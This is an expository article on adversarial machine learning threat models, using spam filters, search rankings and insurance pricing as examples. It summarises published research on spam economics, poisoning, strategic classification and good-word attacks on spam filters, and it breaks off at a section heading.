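# Who attacks learned systems and why: threat models from spam filtering, web search and insurance

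## Learned filters and rankings, and the assumption an attacker breaks

Adversarial machine learning is the study of machine learning in settings where somebody gains from making it fail. It studies learned systems, which are filters, rankings, prices and payment formulas whose rules come from data instead of being written by hand, as in older systems. An adversary, or attacker, is a party that gains from such a system's errors or disclosures and acts to cause them. The field developed between 2004 and 2011, mostly around spam, and a spam filter is still the easiest example to follow.

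### How a filter scores a message

A spam filter is built from training data, which consists of old messages already sorted into spam and legitimate mail. The designer picks features, which are properties a program can check, such as whether the word "free" occurs. A learning algorithm then fits a classifier, a rule that uses a new message's features to label it as spam or legitimate. Most classifiers compute a number, called the score, and compare it with a threshold. In the simplest family, linear classifiers, every feature has a weight, the score is the sum of the weights of the features present, and the filter labels a message as spam if its score is above the threshold. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, note that many spam filters are linear classifiers.

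Such a filter can make two kinds of error. Computer security researchers conventionally call the harmful class "positive", so a false positive is a legitimate message that the filter blocks, and a false negative is a spam message that it lets through.

The weights in a naive Bayes filter, the classic kind, come from counting. For each word the algorithm compares the share of spam that contains it with the share of legitimate mail that contains it, and takes the logarithm of the ratio. These log-odds add up:

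log [P(spam | message) / P(legitimate | message)] = log [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + the sum over words of log [P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate)]

The method is called "naive" because it treats words as independent once the class is known, which they are not. Suppose the training data contain 1,000 spam and 1,000 legitimate messages, so the first term on the right is zero. Suppose also that a new message reads "free watch meeting".

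| Word | In spam | In legitimate mail | Ratio | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| free | 400 of 1,000 | 50 of 1,000 | 8 | +2.08 |
| watch | 120 of 1,000 | 20 of 1,000 | 6 | +1.79 |
| meeting | 10 of 1,000 | 100 of 1,000 | 0.1 | −2.30 |
| Total | | | 4.8 | +1.57 |

The odds are 4.8 to 1 that the message is spam, a probability of 83%. (A full filter also adds a term for each word on its list that the message lacks. The sum here leaves those out.)

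Whether 83% is enough to block the message depends on how much harm each kind of error does. In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues derive the rule that a filter should block a message when the odds of spam exceed the loss from blocking a legitimate message divided by the loss from letting spam through. If the two losses are equal, the threshold is odds of 1 to 1, or a log-odds of zero, and the filter blocks the message. Sahami, Dumais and colleagues thought blocking a legitimate message was far worse than letting spam through. In *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail* (1998), the first research paper on such filters, they set the threshold at 99.9%, which is odds of 999 to 1, or a log-odds of 6.9. With that threshold, the filter lets the same message through.

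Nobody had a good way of setting the ratio. Fawcett's *"In vivo" spam filtering* collects some of the attempts. The programmer Paul Graham counted the words of his legitimate mail twice, and a 2003 data-mining contest capped false positives at 1% without giving a reason. Fawcett thinks only the person who reads the mail can say how bad a mistake is, but he agrees with the filter makers that false positives are usually far worse than missed spam. If a filter loses even a few real letters, its user goes back to checking the spam folder, and the filter saves no work.

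Sahami and colleagues also tried their filter on one person's actual mail. They trained it on 2,593 messages from the previous year and tested it on the 222 that arrived in the following week. It caught 36 of the 45 junk messages and blocked 3 of the 177 legitimate ones. That is a good result for one user and one week, and they judged the method practical for commercial use. Some of the evidence the filter used looks fragile in hindsight, though. Besides words, it could use facts about how a message was sent, for instance that most junk went out at night. That was true of senders who had no learned filter to beat, and a sender can change when mail goes out with almost no effort.

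### What a low training error promises

Fitting a classifier usually means choosing, from some set of candidate rules, the one with the smallest total error on the training data. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, write it as

f* = the f in F that minimises Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where F is the set of candidates, xᵢ and yᵢ are the features and true label of the i-th training message, and ℓ is the loss, a penalty for getting that message wrong.

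The designer wants a filter with a small expected loss on future mail, since the labels of the training messages are already known. Let P_T be the distribution behind the training data and P_E the distribution of the mail the filter will receive in use. As the training set grows, a rule's average loss on it approaches the rule's expected loss under P_T. The stationarity assumption is that P_T and P_E are the same distribution, so that minimising the expected loss under P_T also minimises it under P_E. Without this assumption, the training error is still an accurate estimate of the loss under P_T, but it gives no reason to expect the filter to do well on new mail, although it may.

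A learned filter can fail even when stationarity holds. Barreno and colleagues give the example of a lookup table that stores every training message with its label, which has no training error but is useless on anything new. Designers deal with this problem, called overfitting, by keeping the candidate rules simple, but simplicity doesn't help a filter when the mail itself has changed.

The invented counts above show how large the gap can get. Suppose a filter lets through any spam containing "meeting", and its only mistakes on the 2,000 training messages are the ten spam messages with that word. Its training error is 0.5%. If every spammer then adds "meeting" to every message, the filter misses all the spam, and its error is 50% if half the mail is spam. The filter's rule has not changed, so measuring its training error again would still give 0.5%.

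Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) observe in *The security of machine learning* that an attacker with some control over either the training data or the later inputs can break stationarity, the assumption that both come from the same distribution. They treat learning in the presence of such an attacker as the central problem. An evasion attack changes an input so that an already trained system misjudges it, while a poisoning attack changes the data that the system learns from.

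### Noise, drift, odd mail and adversaries

Many things besides an attacker introduce errors into the data or shift its distribution. The remedy depends on the cause, so it matters which one a designer is facing.

The first case is noise, where a user clicks the wrong button on one message in twenty, at random. In the example, about 100 of the 2,000 training messages then get the wrong label. The word "meeting" now seems to occur in 14.5 spam messages per thousand and 95.5 legitimate ones, and its log-odds move from −2.30 to −1.89. Every other word also becomes weaker evidence, but no word switches from indicating one class to indicating the other. If p and q are a word's true shares in the two classes and η is the rate of random mislabelling, the difference between the shares shrinks from p − q to (1 − 2η)(p − q), which keeps its sign for any η below one half, so more data will repair the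 damage.

Now suppose the 100 messages come from an attacker, who sends them as extra spam, all containing "meeting", and the filter trains on them with their correct label. The word now occurs in 110 of 1,100 spam messages, or 10%, the same rate as in legitimate mail, so its log-odds are zero. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) restates two standard results that show a similar difference between random and adversarial noise. Many efficient algorithms can be adapted to learn to any desired accuracy under random label noise at any rate bounded below one half, but in several models of adversarial noise, the attacker's share of the data sets a minimum error that no algorithm can get below.

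Drift is change that nobody aims at the filter. Fawcett ran a statistical test on an archive of one recipient's spam from 2002 and found that the word "christmas" surged late in the year, as would be expected every year. In April 2003 a flood of spam advertised playing cards with the faces of Iraq's most wanted men. It subsided quickly, and the words peculiar to it soon predicted very little. The proportion of spam also changes, and Fawcett cites a one-month trial in which it ranged from 32% to 90% of a day's mail. In the formula above, that shifts the first term from −0.75 to +2.20, a bigger swing than any single word in the example can produce.

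Dalvi and colleagues treat a change as an attack rather than drift if it is a function of the classifier, meaning that the mail would not have changed in this way without the filter. The playing cards count as drift, since the seller wanted to sell cards and would have written much the same advertisement without a filter. Fawcett's other examples do not, since nobody writes "v.ia.g.ra" to make a product more attractive. The test is clear in principle but hard to run on real data, because both kinds of change come from the same senders, often in the same message, and a mail archive does not record why a word appeared.

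The usual remedy for drift is to retrain on recent mail. Barreno and colleagues noted in 2006 that a system that keeps learning can adapt to changing conditions, but it also gives an adversary a continuing chance to steer what it learns, perhaps too gradually for anyone to notice.

Honest users also send mail that looks unusual. One of the three legitimate messages that Sahami and colleagues' filter blocked began "Check out this spam..." and quoted a junk message in full. A filter that uses only words is unlikely to tell such a message from the junk it quotes. The sender wanted the message to arrive, and both sender and recipient lost by the filter's mistake, whereas an adversary gains from the mistakes they cause. Defenders therefore can't treat everything unusual as hostile without also blocking mail from honest users like this one.

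### Three parties with a motive

A spammer wants to get messages past a filter to people who did not ask for them. Each false negative is a chance of a sale, so the spammer has reason to find out which words make the filter more likely to classify a message as legitimate.

Like a filter, a web search ranking relies on a score, but it uses the score to put pages in order. Visitors mostly go to pages near the top, so a publisher can gain by changing the text or links used to compute the score without improving the page.

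An insurer could profit from disclosure by matching anonymised medical records to the names of its applicants and learning who is likely to be expensive. Insurers can also gain from error when a formula fitted to past data uses diagnoses they supply to set what they are paid for each person they cover.

### How the field formed

Learning theorists studied adversaries before anyone had a commercial attacker in mind. In their 1993 analysis of learning from malicious errors, Michael Kearns and Ming Li gave the example of faulty hardware, which might seldom fail but could corrupt the data unpredictably when it did. They assumed an adversary trying to defeat the algorithm because a guarantee that holds against such an adversary holds against any fault. Their bound on what a learner can achieve comes up again below, in the discussion of spam filter poisoning.

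A mail program with a probabilistic filter appeared in 1996, the paper by Sahami and colleagues followed in 1998, and an essay by Graham made the method popular in 2002. In 2004 Dalvi and colleagues, at the University of Washington, reported that spammers had learned to defeat such filters by adding words typical of legitimate mail and breaking up words typical of spam, and that the filters' makers could respond only by repeatedly rebuilding them by hand. Dalvi and colleagues proposed treating classification as a game in which each side has costs and plays its best move against the other, which makes it possible to calculate when an attack is worth its cost.

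They made the calculation possible by assuming that each player knows the other's costs and that the attacker knows the filter completely. A year later Lowd, also at Washington, and Meek, at Microsoft Research, called complete knowledge of the filter unrealistic. They asked instead how many test messages an attacker must send to find one that gets through at low cost. In 2006 Barreno and colleagues at Berkeley proposed a taxonomy that sorts attacks by how they influence the learner, what kind of harm they do and how specific their target is.

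In December 2007, the NIPS workshop *Machine Learning in Adversarial Environments for Computer Security* brought the two communities together. In their call, the organizers asked whether different security applications had problems and solutions in common, and whether learning could work well against adversaries. Chan and Lippmann (2006) had already counted two earlier meetings on learning and security, from 2003 and 2004. Two syntheses with Berkeley authors followed the 2007 workshop. In 2010, Barreno and colleagues extended the taxonomy and tried it out on SpamBayes, a widely used open-source spam filter. In *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2011), Huang, Joseph and colleagues still described the field as emerging.

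Most of this early record concerns spam, and there is less evidence for the claims about other domains. Rubinstein's 2010 Berkeley thesis, *Secure Learning and Learning for Security*, lists web search, online advertising, finance and health services among the areas where adversaries have an incentive to attack a learner. But its two large case studies of poisoning concern an email filter and a network traffic monitor.

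## Who gains from a wrong decision, and when an attack pays

A threat model is a description of who might attack a system and how. It has four parts: the attacker's incentive, goal, knowledge and capabilities. The incentive is what the attacker stands to gain, and the goal is what the system must do for the attacker to gain it. A spammer's incentive is money from sales, and the goal is a false negative. Knowledge is what the attacker knows about the system, such as which words a filter counts, and capabilities are what the attacker can change. In 2010, Barreno and colleagues used only two headings, one for goals and incentives and one for capabilities, including knowledge.

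Two attackers can share a goal, such as causing the same error, but have different incentives and so give up at different costs. Barreno and colleagues imagine an unscrupulous merchant who wants a security system to block a competitor's customers as intruders. The merchant will stop once causing these false positives costs more than the competitor's lost sales are worth. A vandal who wants the same customers blocked has no such limit.

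### Why a designer should expect attacks

Someone will probably attack a learned system sooner or later if they profit from an error, control some of the system's input, and can change that input for less than the error earns them. Any of these three conditions can be false.

Often nobody profits from a wrong decision, as when Sahami and colleagues' filter blocked the friendly message that quoted some spam. It can also be unclear whether a decision was wrong. Chiao and MacKie-Mason (2012) treat commercial spam as advertising if it is neither deceptive nor malicious, and hold that some people want to receive it. If a recipient wants the offer, the filter is wrong to block it.

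In other cases the party that would profit cannot change the input. An applicant for life insurance would gain if the insurer's formula used an age ten years too low, but they can't alter their date of birth. This protection may not last, though. When mail servers began refusing messages from internet addresses known for spam, spammers could reword their messages but couldn't repair an address's reputation. According to *Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008), they responded by sending their mail through other people's computers, which led to large botnets, or networks of hijacked machines. Even so, 81% of the hijacked machines that reported back on their deliveries appeared on one blacklist. Most of these were listed before they received their orders, and half of the rest were added within an hour and a half.

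The change needed to fool a system can also remove most of what the attacker would gain. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a message with a link to malware. Without the link, the message might pass the filter, but the spammer would have little reason to send it.

### The spammer's break-even point

For a spammer the comparison of cost and earnings comes down to a few quantities. Let N be the number of messages sent, d the share that mail servers accept, s the number of sales per accepted message, m the spammer's margin on a sale, and c the cost of sending one message. The profit is

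N × (d × s × m − c)

and the campaign pays if d × s × m is greater than c. The number of messages does not affect whether this condition holds. It only multiplies the result, so a spammer who makes money on one message has every reason to send as many as possible. (Fixed costs, such as writing the software, set a minimum size.)

Advertisers who use paper mail face the same condition with a much larger c. Kanich and colleagues put the cost of paper mail at $250 to $1,000 per thousand letters and the average response rate at 2.15%, so even at the lowest price each response costs about $12. Sending spam cost a little under $80 per million messages. At that price, a campaign can break even at a response rate that would lose a paper advertiser money.

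The quantity s is the hard one to measure because it depends on what millions of strangers do with their mail. Kanich and colleagues measured it from inside Storm, a botnet that was sending spam for an online pharmacy. Storm's master servers sent orders to the hijacked machines through relays. The researchers ran eight of these relays and rewrote the orders so that links in the spam led to a copy of the pharmacy's website that the researchers controlled. Visitors could fill a shopping cart there, but the checkout button returned an error page, and the researchers counted each attempt to check out as a sale. They observed the pharmacy campaign for 26 days in March and April 2008.

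| Quantity | Measured or estimated value |
|---|---|
| Messages sent (N) | 347,590,389 |
| Share accepted by mail servers (d) | 23.8%, or about 82.7 million |
| Visits to the site | 10,522 |
| Sales | 28 |
| Sales per accepted message (s) | 1 in about 3 million |
| Total revenue | $2,731.88, or $97.57 a sale |
| Spammer's margin at a 50% commission (m) | $48.78 a sale |

With these numbers, d × s × m comes to $3.93 per million messages. A spammer who paid the retail price of $80 per million would lose about $76 on each million. Kanich and colleagues conclude that retail delivery would have to be 20 times cheaper to make sense.

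Yet Storm went on sending pharmacy spam. The researchers suggest that the botnet's owners ran the campaign themselves and so paid nothing per message. Only the owners had a reason to send the messages that spread Storm to new machines, and the pharmacy messages went to almost the same mix of mail providers. If so, the owners' main cost would be labour, which the researchers guess at two or three good programmers. They estimate that they saw about 1.5% of the botnet. Scaled up to the whole botnet, the pharmacy campaign would bring in about $3.5 million a year, and the spammer would get half.

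The researchers themselves say these figures are rough. They could not check that anyone who clicked the checkout button would really have paid, and they warn strongly against applying the rate to other campaigns. Because 28 is a small count, chance alone could put the underlying number anywhere from about 19 to 40, but even with 40 sales a spammer paying the retail price would lose heavily. Other campaigns may have done far better. The researchers mention a 2003 newspaper investigation of a man who sold a herbal stimulant by e-mail, apparently making one sale per 2,800 messages, which is over 4,000 times Storm's rate.

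The condition can also be used to estimate the value of getting past a filter. Mail servers accept many messages only to put them in a junk folder, so s includes the filter's effect. Kanich and colleagues had Storm send messages to their own test accounts. About 7 in 100,000 pharmacy messages reached the inbox at Gmail and none did at Hotmail, while a commercial filtering appliance let through 131 in 100,000. If new wording doubled the number of messages reaching inboxes and readers responded as before, Storm's owners would gain another $1.75 million a year and could afford to pay someone to find that wording. A spammer paying the retail price would still lose money on every message, so the same attack would not be worth making on its own.

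Spammers earn little compared with the harm they cause. Rao and Reiley (2012), in *The Economics of Spam*, estimate that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, less than the often-cited $50 billion. They put the worldwide gross revenue of spammers and the merchants they advertised for at about $200 million. That is about $100 of harm for each dollar of revenue, and the true ratio should be higher because the harm estimate covers only the United States.

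To keep their analysis simple, Barreno and colleagues generally assume that the attacker gains about as much as the defender loses. But by Rao and Reiley's estimate, a defender against spam who judged the attacker's budget by their own losses would overestimate it about a hundredfold. A defence that takes a modest amount of revenue from spammers could therefore prevent a great deal of harm. Kanich and colleagues thought spammers' margins were thin enough for new defences to hurt them.

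### What a place in the search results is worth

A publisher earns money from visits instead of sales. Suppose people search for a phrase q times a month, each visit earns the publisher v, and a page's click rate rises from r₁ to r₂ when it moves up the results. The move is worth q × (r₂ − r₁) × v a month, and paying for it makes sense if it costs less than that.

Click rates fall steeply down a page of search results. Search Engine Journal's *Over 25% of People Click the First Google Search Result* reports figures from around 2020 that the search-data firm Sistrix calculated from billions of results. On average, people clicked on the first ordinary result 28.5% of the time, the second 15%, the third 11% and the tenth 2.5%. If a phrase gets 100,000 searches a month and a publisher earns two cents a visit, moving from tenth place to first brings 26,000 more visits, worth $520 a month. Moving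 from third to second is worth $80 a month, but moving from second to first is worth $270, so publishers already near the top have a strong reason to keep trying to move up.

Newer figures for each position differ widely. The marketing site Mad Monkey Media puts the first result at 39.8% in 2025, slightly higher than the year before, while *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) cites a fall from 27% to 11%. The two sources almost certainly cover different mixes of searches.

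A better-documented study suggests that the high figure does not hold for searches in general. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, recorded the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. People clicked on a search result in 8% of visits to pages with an AI Overview, a summary that Google's software writes and places at the top, and in 15% of visits to pages without one. The study does not divide the clicks by position, but the first result can't get more clicks than all the results together. The study may have missed some clicks, because the researchers collected the result pages in April and could match a click only to a link that was still there.

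Searches that produce an AI Overview may differ from those that don't, so this comparison alone cannot show that the summaries reduce clicks. A field experiment in early 2026 gives better evidence. Its designers, writing on the economics site ProMarket, describe randomly assigning over 1,000 people to see Google with or without the summaries for two weeks. When a summary appeared, clicks on ordinary results fell by about 40%. If the loss is the same at every position, the $520 in the example drops to $312.

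Losing search traffic can seriously hurt a publisher. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* reports that Business Insider's traffic from ordinary search results fell by 55% between April 2022 and April 2025, and that the company cut 21% of its staff as a result. Business Insider is probably an extreme case. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) cites a survey of premium publishers whose visits from Google over eight weeks in mid-2025 were down by a median of 10% from a year earlier.

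When search results get fewer clicks, each position is worth less, but publishers still have an incentive to manipulate the rankings because one page can rise only if another falls. Once a rival starts paying for links, publishers who would rather not may have to pay too to keep their position.

### What an insurer gains by telling people apart

Insurers often know less about their customers' health than the customers do. If everyone pays the same price, insurance is a bargain for people who expect high medical bills and a poor deal for people who expect low ones. As a result, the people most eager to buy are those who will cost the insurer the most, which economists call adverse selection.

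In a pool where 90% of people cost an insurer 3,000 a year and 10% cost 23,000, the average cost is 0.9 × 3,000 + 0.1 × 23,000 = 5,000, so an insurer that charges everyone 5,000 breaks even, ignoring its own expenses. If half of the healthier people decide that 5,000 is too much and leave, the average cost of those who stay rises to about 6,600. If the insurer raises its price to match, more of the healthier people leave, and the average rises again. If all the healthier people leave, the average reaches 23,000.

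A competitor that can tell the two groups apart can draw the healthier people away by offering them a price of 3,500. In a pool of 100 people, 90 accept, and the competitor earns 500 on each, or 45,000 in all. Those customers save 1,500 each, or 135,000 in all. The first insurer keeps the ten expensive people at a price of 5,000 and loses 18,000 on each. Its total loss of 180,000 equals the combined gain of the competitor and its customers, since nobody has become healthier or cheaper to treat. If the first insurer raises its price to cover its costs, the ten sick people pay the 180,000.

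The first insurer's price was an accurate prediction for the old pool. The competitor changed who remained in the pool without altering anyone's data, and that broke the stationarity assumption just as a spammer's new wording does.

The example also shows what medical information is worth to the competitor. With perfect knowledge it earns 45,000 from 100 people, so it could pay up to 450 for each person it checks. Imperfect knowledge is worth less, because at a price of 3,500 the competitor loses 19,500 on each sick customer, as much as it earns from 39 healthy ones. If it accepts all 90 healthy people, it still makes a profit after mistaking two of the ten sick people for healthy, but not three. Weak predictors such as a postcode would rarely be that accurate, but a person's own medical records might be.

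An insurer that gets such information by matching anonymised records to names does not change any input, and the system that released the records may have made no error. The argument about profitable errors must therefore also cover disclosures, comparing the value of the information with the cost of getting it. Laws that limit insurers' use of data raise that cost. The incentive can also reverse, because an insurer whose payment rises with the illnesses on its members' records gains when they look sicker.

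### When gaming is an attack

Many people who change their behaviour to get a better decision from a learned system break no rule, so they are harder to call attackers than spammers are. Hardt and colleagues begin with an example from school admissions. Studies have found that children with many books at home tend to do well at school, so a school might use the number of books to predict which applicants will succeed. Parents who learn of this can fill an attic with books that nobody reads. Hardt and colleagues call this gaming, which they define as using methods that bring an unintended advantage without being dishonest or against the rules.

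They model it as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a classifier f, which gives +1 to applicants it accepts and −1 to those it rejects. Contestant starts with features x and may change them to y at a cost c(x, y). Contestant's payoff is

f(y) − c(x, y)

Being accepted instead of rejected raises f by 2, so a Contestant who would be rejected changes their features only if some accepted y has a cost below 2. The spammer's break-even condition is a special case of this rule. Jury's payoff is the probability that f(y), the decision after any change, matches h(x), the correct decision for the original features.

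Suppose that the applicants who will succeed are those with more than 100 books, and that each extra book costs 0.04, so a family will buy up to 49 books to get in. If the school accepts anyone with more than 100 books, every family with at least 52 gets in. If it requires at least 150, a family with 101 books can buy the other 49, while a family with 100 would need 50, which cost exactly 2 and are not worth buying. The school now makes only correct decisions, but qualified families with fewer than 150 books have to buy books they won't read, and Jury's payoff doesn't include that expense.

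Raising the threshold works here because the cost of a change depends only on the difference between the price of the old features and the price of the new ones. For costs of roughly this kind, Hardt and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that comes as close as desired to the best possible accuracy. They prove that for general costs, even getting near the best accuracy is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. In tests on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, their algorithm beat a standard classifier even when there was little gaming and the assumed costs were only roughly right.

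Throughout, h(x) depends on the features before the change. This suits the unread books, since buying them does nothing for the child, but it suits web pages less well. Suppose a search engine favours long, detailed pages that many other sites link to. One publisher tests ten kettles and prints the measurements, and other sites link to them. Another pads out the manufacturers' descriptions and buys links. Both pages rise, and both publishers acted because of the ranking, so both changes count as attacks under Dalvi and colleagues' test, which is whether the change is a function of the classifier. Hardt and colleagues' model has the same difficulty. If the page with the measurements was poor before the tests, its new position counts as a mistake, although readers are better off.

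The two publishers differ in whether the page became more useful as its score rose. The one who tested kettles gains from a correct ranking. The one who bought links gains only if the search engine ranks the page higher than it deserves, which makes that publisher an adversary. The parents with the full attic are adversaries too. In this sense gaming is an attack even when it is legal. Whether someone broke a rule helps decide if they deserve a penalty, but the system makes the same error either way.

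Still, there is good reason not to treat everyone who responds to a system as hostile. If a search engine demoted every page whose score had recently risen, it would punish the publisher who did the tests. Both publishers want the same $520 a month, and one who cares only about money will choose the cheaper way to get it. If testing the kettles costs $400 a month and faking the signs of quality costs $100, that publisher will fake them. If the search engine can raise the cost of faking above $400, the same publisher has a reason to test kettles.

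## Padding spam with innocent words

In a good-word attack, a spammer leaves the advertisement unchanged but adds words typical of legitimate mail so that an already trained filter lets the message through. This takes very little effort because a filter that scores words also scores those that have nothing to do with the offer.

*So Far, So Good* (Graham, 2003) identifies only two ways to get spam past Bayesian filters, which include naive Bayes: add more good words or use fewer bad ones. Misspelling is a way to use fewer bad words, since "vi@gra" is a new word to a filter trained only on the usual spelling. Putting the advertisement in a picture goes further, because it leaves no text to count. Spammers add random strings of characters to get past a different kind of filter, which stores a fingerprint of each known spam message and blocks exact copies. A few random characters give every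 copy a new fingerprint, but they don't make the message look legitimate to a learned filter.

*On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters* (Wittel and Wu, 2004) points out that most of what these tricks produce appears only in spam. Once a filter has trained on a few messages containing "vi@gra", that spelling is stronger evidence of spam than the correct one, which doctors and patients also use. Good words don't have this weakness because they are common in legitimate mail, and a filter that learns to count them as evidence of spam will block some of that mail.

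### Why nine words are enough

Suppose a naive Bayes filter blocks every message with log-odds above 0, and a spam message scores +6.5, or odds of 665 to 1 that it is spam. The spammer has a list of words that are each about 2.2 times as common in legitimate mail as in spam, so each word lowers the score by 0.8. Eight of these words bring the score down to +0.1, which is still blocked. A ninth brings it to −0.7, or odds of 2 to 1 that the message is legitimate, and the message gets through. In general, the spammer needs at least (s − T)/g words, where s is the message's score, T is the threshold and g is the amount each word takes off.

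A stricter threshold hardly helps. If the filter blocks everything scoring above −2, the spammer must add 11 innocent words instead of nine, but legitimate mail gets through only if the filter gives it at least an 88% chance of being legitimate.

The filter adds up log-odds because it treats words as independent. But a message that contains "meeting" often contains "agenda" and "minutes" too, so the second and third words add little evidence. The filter still counts all three in full. The sum also has no lower limit, so enough good words can outweigh the words in any advertisement. Cutting words from the sales pitch may lose sales, but a reader can skip a paragraph of padding below it.

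The attack is even easier against filters that count repeated words. Virus Bulletin's *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack* (2006) explains that POPFile counts every repetition of a word, while SpamBayes, another free filter, records only whether the word occurs in a message, and shows how a spammer can exploit this difference to get past POPFile. In the article's example, a spammer facing a filter that counts repetitions could use one good word nine times.

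### Guessing without feedback

Padding became common quickly. In January 2004, the mailing list Information Security News carried a news report in which the SpamBayes developer Anthony Baxter said at least half the spam he looked at contained a paragraph or two of random text. Until shortly before then, he had seen one or two such messages a week.

People disagreed about whether padding worked. Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, noticed that companies' opinions depended on what they sold. Two companies with other kinds of filter said that padding beat Bayesian filters, while a company with a Bayesian filter said it had little effect. Graham had argued in 2002 that padding would fail because the words that best identify legitimate mail, such as the names of a person's friends and the terms they use at work, differ for each recipient and spammers can't know them.

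Graham-Cumming, who worked on POPFile, had tested this for a conference at MIT in 2004. When he added random words to a short spam message, only 0.04% of the copies got through. He then gave the attacker feedback by putting a web bug in each message. A web bug is a remote image that loads when someone opens the message, so the sender can tell that it arrived. He used a second Bayesian filter to learn which added words appeared in the messages that got through. After 10,000 messages to a single user, he had a small set of words that could get spam through. They apparently included "Berkshire" and "Marriott". A contributor to the mailing-list thread *spam classification breaker* guessed that Graham-Cumming had once attended a conference in Berkshire and stayed at a Marriott hotel.

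Graham was right that personal filters are hard to beat, but the reason is mostly economic. At the 2008 retail price of $80 per million, 10,000 messages cost 80 cents. A spammer would have had to send about 200,000 messages in Storm's pharmacy campaign to earn that much. The search is therefore not worth doing for any single reader, though it could easily be for a filter shared by a million accounts.

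Wittel and Wu tried padding without feedback on two filters, SpamBayes and CRM114. They took one short spam message that both filters caught and added between 10 and 400 words, making 1,000 versions for each number. In one set of tests the words came from a dictionary, and in the other from a list of common English words. CRM114 caught every version. SpamBayes, which can also label a message "unsure", did much worse:

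| Words added | Dictionary words: spam / unsure / legitimate | Common words: spam / unsure / legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 484 / 516 / 0 | 16 / 984 / 0 |
| 100 | 22 / 978 / 0 | 0 / 57 / 943 |
| 200 | 0 / 731 / 269 | 0 / 0 / 1,000 |
| 400 | 0 / 142 / 858 | 0 / 0 / 1,000 |

Adding 50 common words made SpamBayes classify nearly all the versions as "unsure", and it took 100 for most of them to pass as legitimate. Graham-Cumming later wrote, incorrectly, that 50 were enough to get a message past the filter. He also reported the criticism that the test messages had very little header information, which most Bayesian filters rely on heavily. Since every version came from the same message, the test can't show how often padding would work on spam in general.

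Wittel and Wu suspected that CRM114 did well because the padding contained sequences of words that it associated with spam. Scoring sequences is a reasonable defence, since a list of good words lacks the phrases of a real letter. Graham reported that a filter of this kind, SpamProbe, caught 99.9% of spam. But a vocabulary of 23,000 words has 529 million possible ordered pairs, most of which will never appear in the training mail, so such a filter needs more memory and more examples. A spammer can also paste in a real paragraph, which contains the phrases that a list of words lacks.

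### Asking the filter

In 2005, Lowd and Meek published the most careful of the early experiments, *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*. They attacked a naive Bayes filter and a maximum-entropy (maxent) filter. Both add up word weights, but the maxent filter sets its weights jointly to predict the training labels as well as possible. They trained both filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled, and set the thresholds so that each blocked 10% of legitimate mail, though some of that 10% was labelling error. They measured an attack by the number of words needed to get half of the blocked spam through.

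Random dictionary words made messages look more like spam. Lowd and Meek think this happened because so much spam already contained random words that they had become a sign of spam, which fits what Baxter saw. Common English words worked, but the spammer needed between 845 and 2,110 of them. Far fewer were needed when the words were common in ordinary English but rare in spam. With the best source of ordinary English for each filter, 112 words were enough for naive Bayes and 149 for maxent.

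Those two figures make the attack look slightly easier than it is. The naive Bayes figure came from using Reuters news articles as the word source and the maxent figure from using Usenet posts, and the best source for one filter was the worst for the other. With the sources swapped, the spammer would need 257 words against naive Bayes and 735 against maxent. Without feedback, a spammer can't know which source to use.

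An attacker who can send test messages can learn which words are "good", meaning that they make the filter more likely to pass a message. Lowd and Meek started with one message that the filter blocked and one that it passed, and changed one into the other a word at a time until the filter's decision flipped. This gave them a message just above the spam threshold. Adding any good word would get it past the filter, so they could test the dictionary one word at a time. A longer search also compared the good words' weights to find the strongest ones.

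| Attack | Naive Bayes: words (test messages) | Maxent: words (test messages) |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| First good words found | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Strongest good words | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

The maxent filter was more accurate than naive Bayes on ordinary mail, missing 31% fewer spam messages, but it was much easier to beat once the attacker had feedback. It doesn't assume that words are independent, so that assumption can't fully explain the filters' vulnerability. The maxent filter also had more extreme weights. Its strongest good word moved a typical blocked message 63% of the way to getting through, against 13% for naive Bayes. When Lowd and Meek trained another maxent filter with smaller weights, attackers needed 60% to 100% more words, though still fewer than for naive Bayes. Shrinking the weights further would have made the filter less accurate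 when nobody was attacking it.

Whether it is worth sending 69,000 test messages to save 140 words depends on how much spam the attacker could then deliver. Lowd and Meek thought 100,000 test messages would be reasonable for getting 10 million messages past a filter, while even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protected only 1,000 accounts.

Graham-Cumming called such attacks trivial to defeat by denying spammers any feedback, which means blocking remote images, error codes and notices of failed delivery. This would probably harm honest senders, who would no longer learn that a message had failed to arrive.

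A public mail service can't stop spammers from testing its filter. Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues note in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010) that a spammer can open an account and send test messages to it. The account would reveal much less if every user had a personal filter, but Lowd and Meek trained one filter for everyone because each Hotmail user had labelled too few messages. They also considered a filter that sometimes gives a wrong answer on purpose, but an attacker can get around this by sending each test several times and going by the majority, and users would still suffer the extra mistakes.

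Frequent retraining was the only defence that Lowd and Meek found effective. They split 10,000 recent messages in half and padded the spam in the first half with up to 100 good words per message. Before retraining, such padding cut the amount of spam blocked by 63% to 87% for naive Bayes and by over 99% for maxent. They then retrained the filters with the padded messages included and tested them on the second half. After retraining, the largest loss in any test was 0.15%, and most of the filters blocked slightly more spam than before the attack.

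These results are probably too optimistic. The spammer used the same word lists before and after retraining, but a real one would look for new words. Lowd and Meek also gave the padded messages whatever weight worked best on the test data. They called the experiment preliminary and said they assumed, and hoped, that a filter can retrain faster than spammers can find new lists. Retraining needs a steady supply of newly labelled mail, and it can make the filter treat ordinary words as signs of spam. Wittel and Wu had already asked how that would affect false positives.

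### The cheapest message that passes

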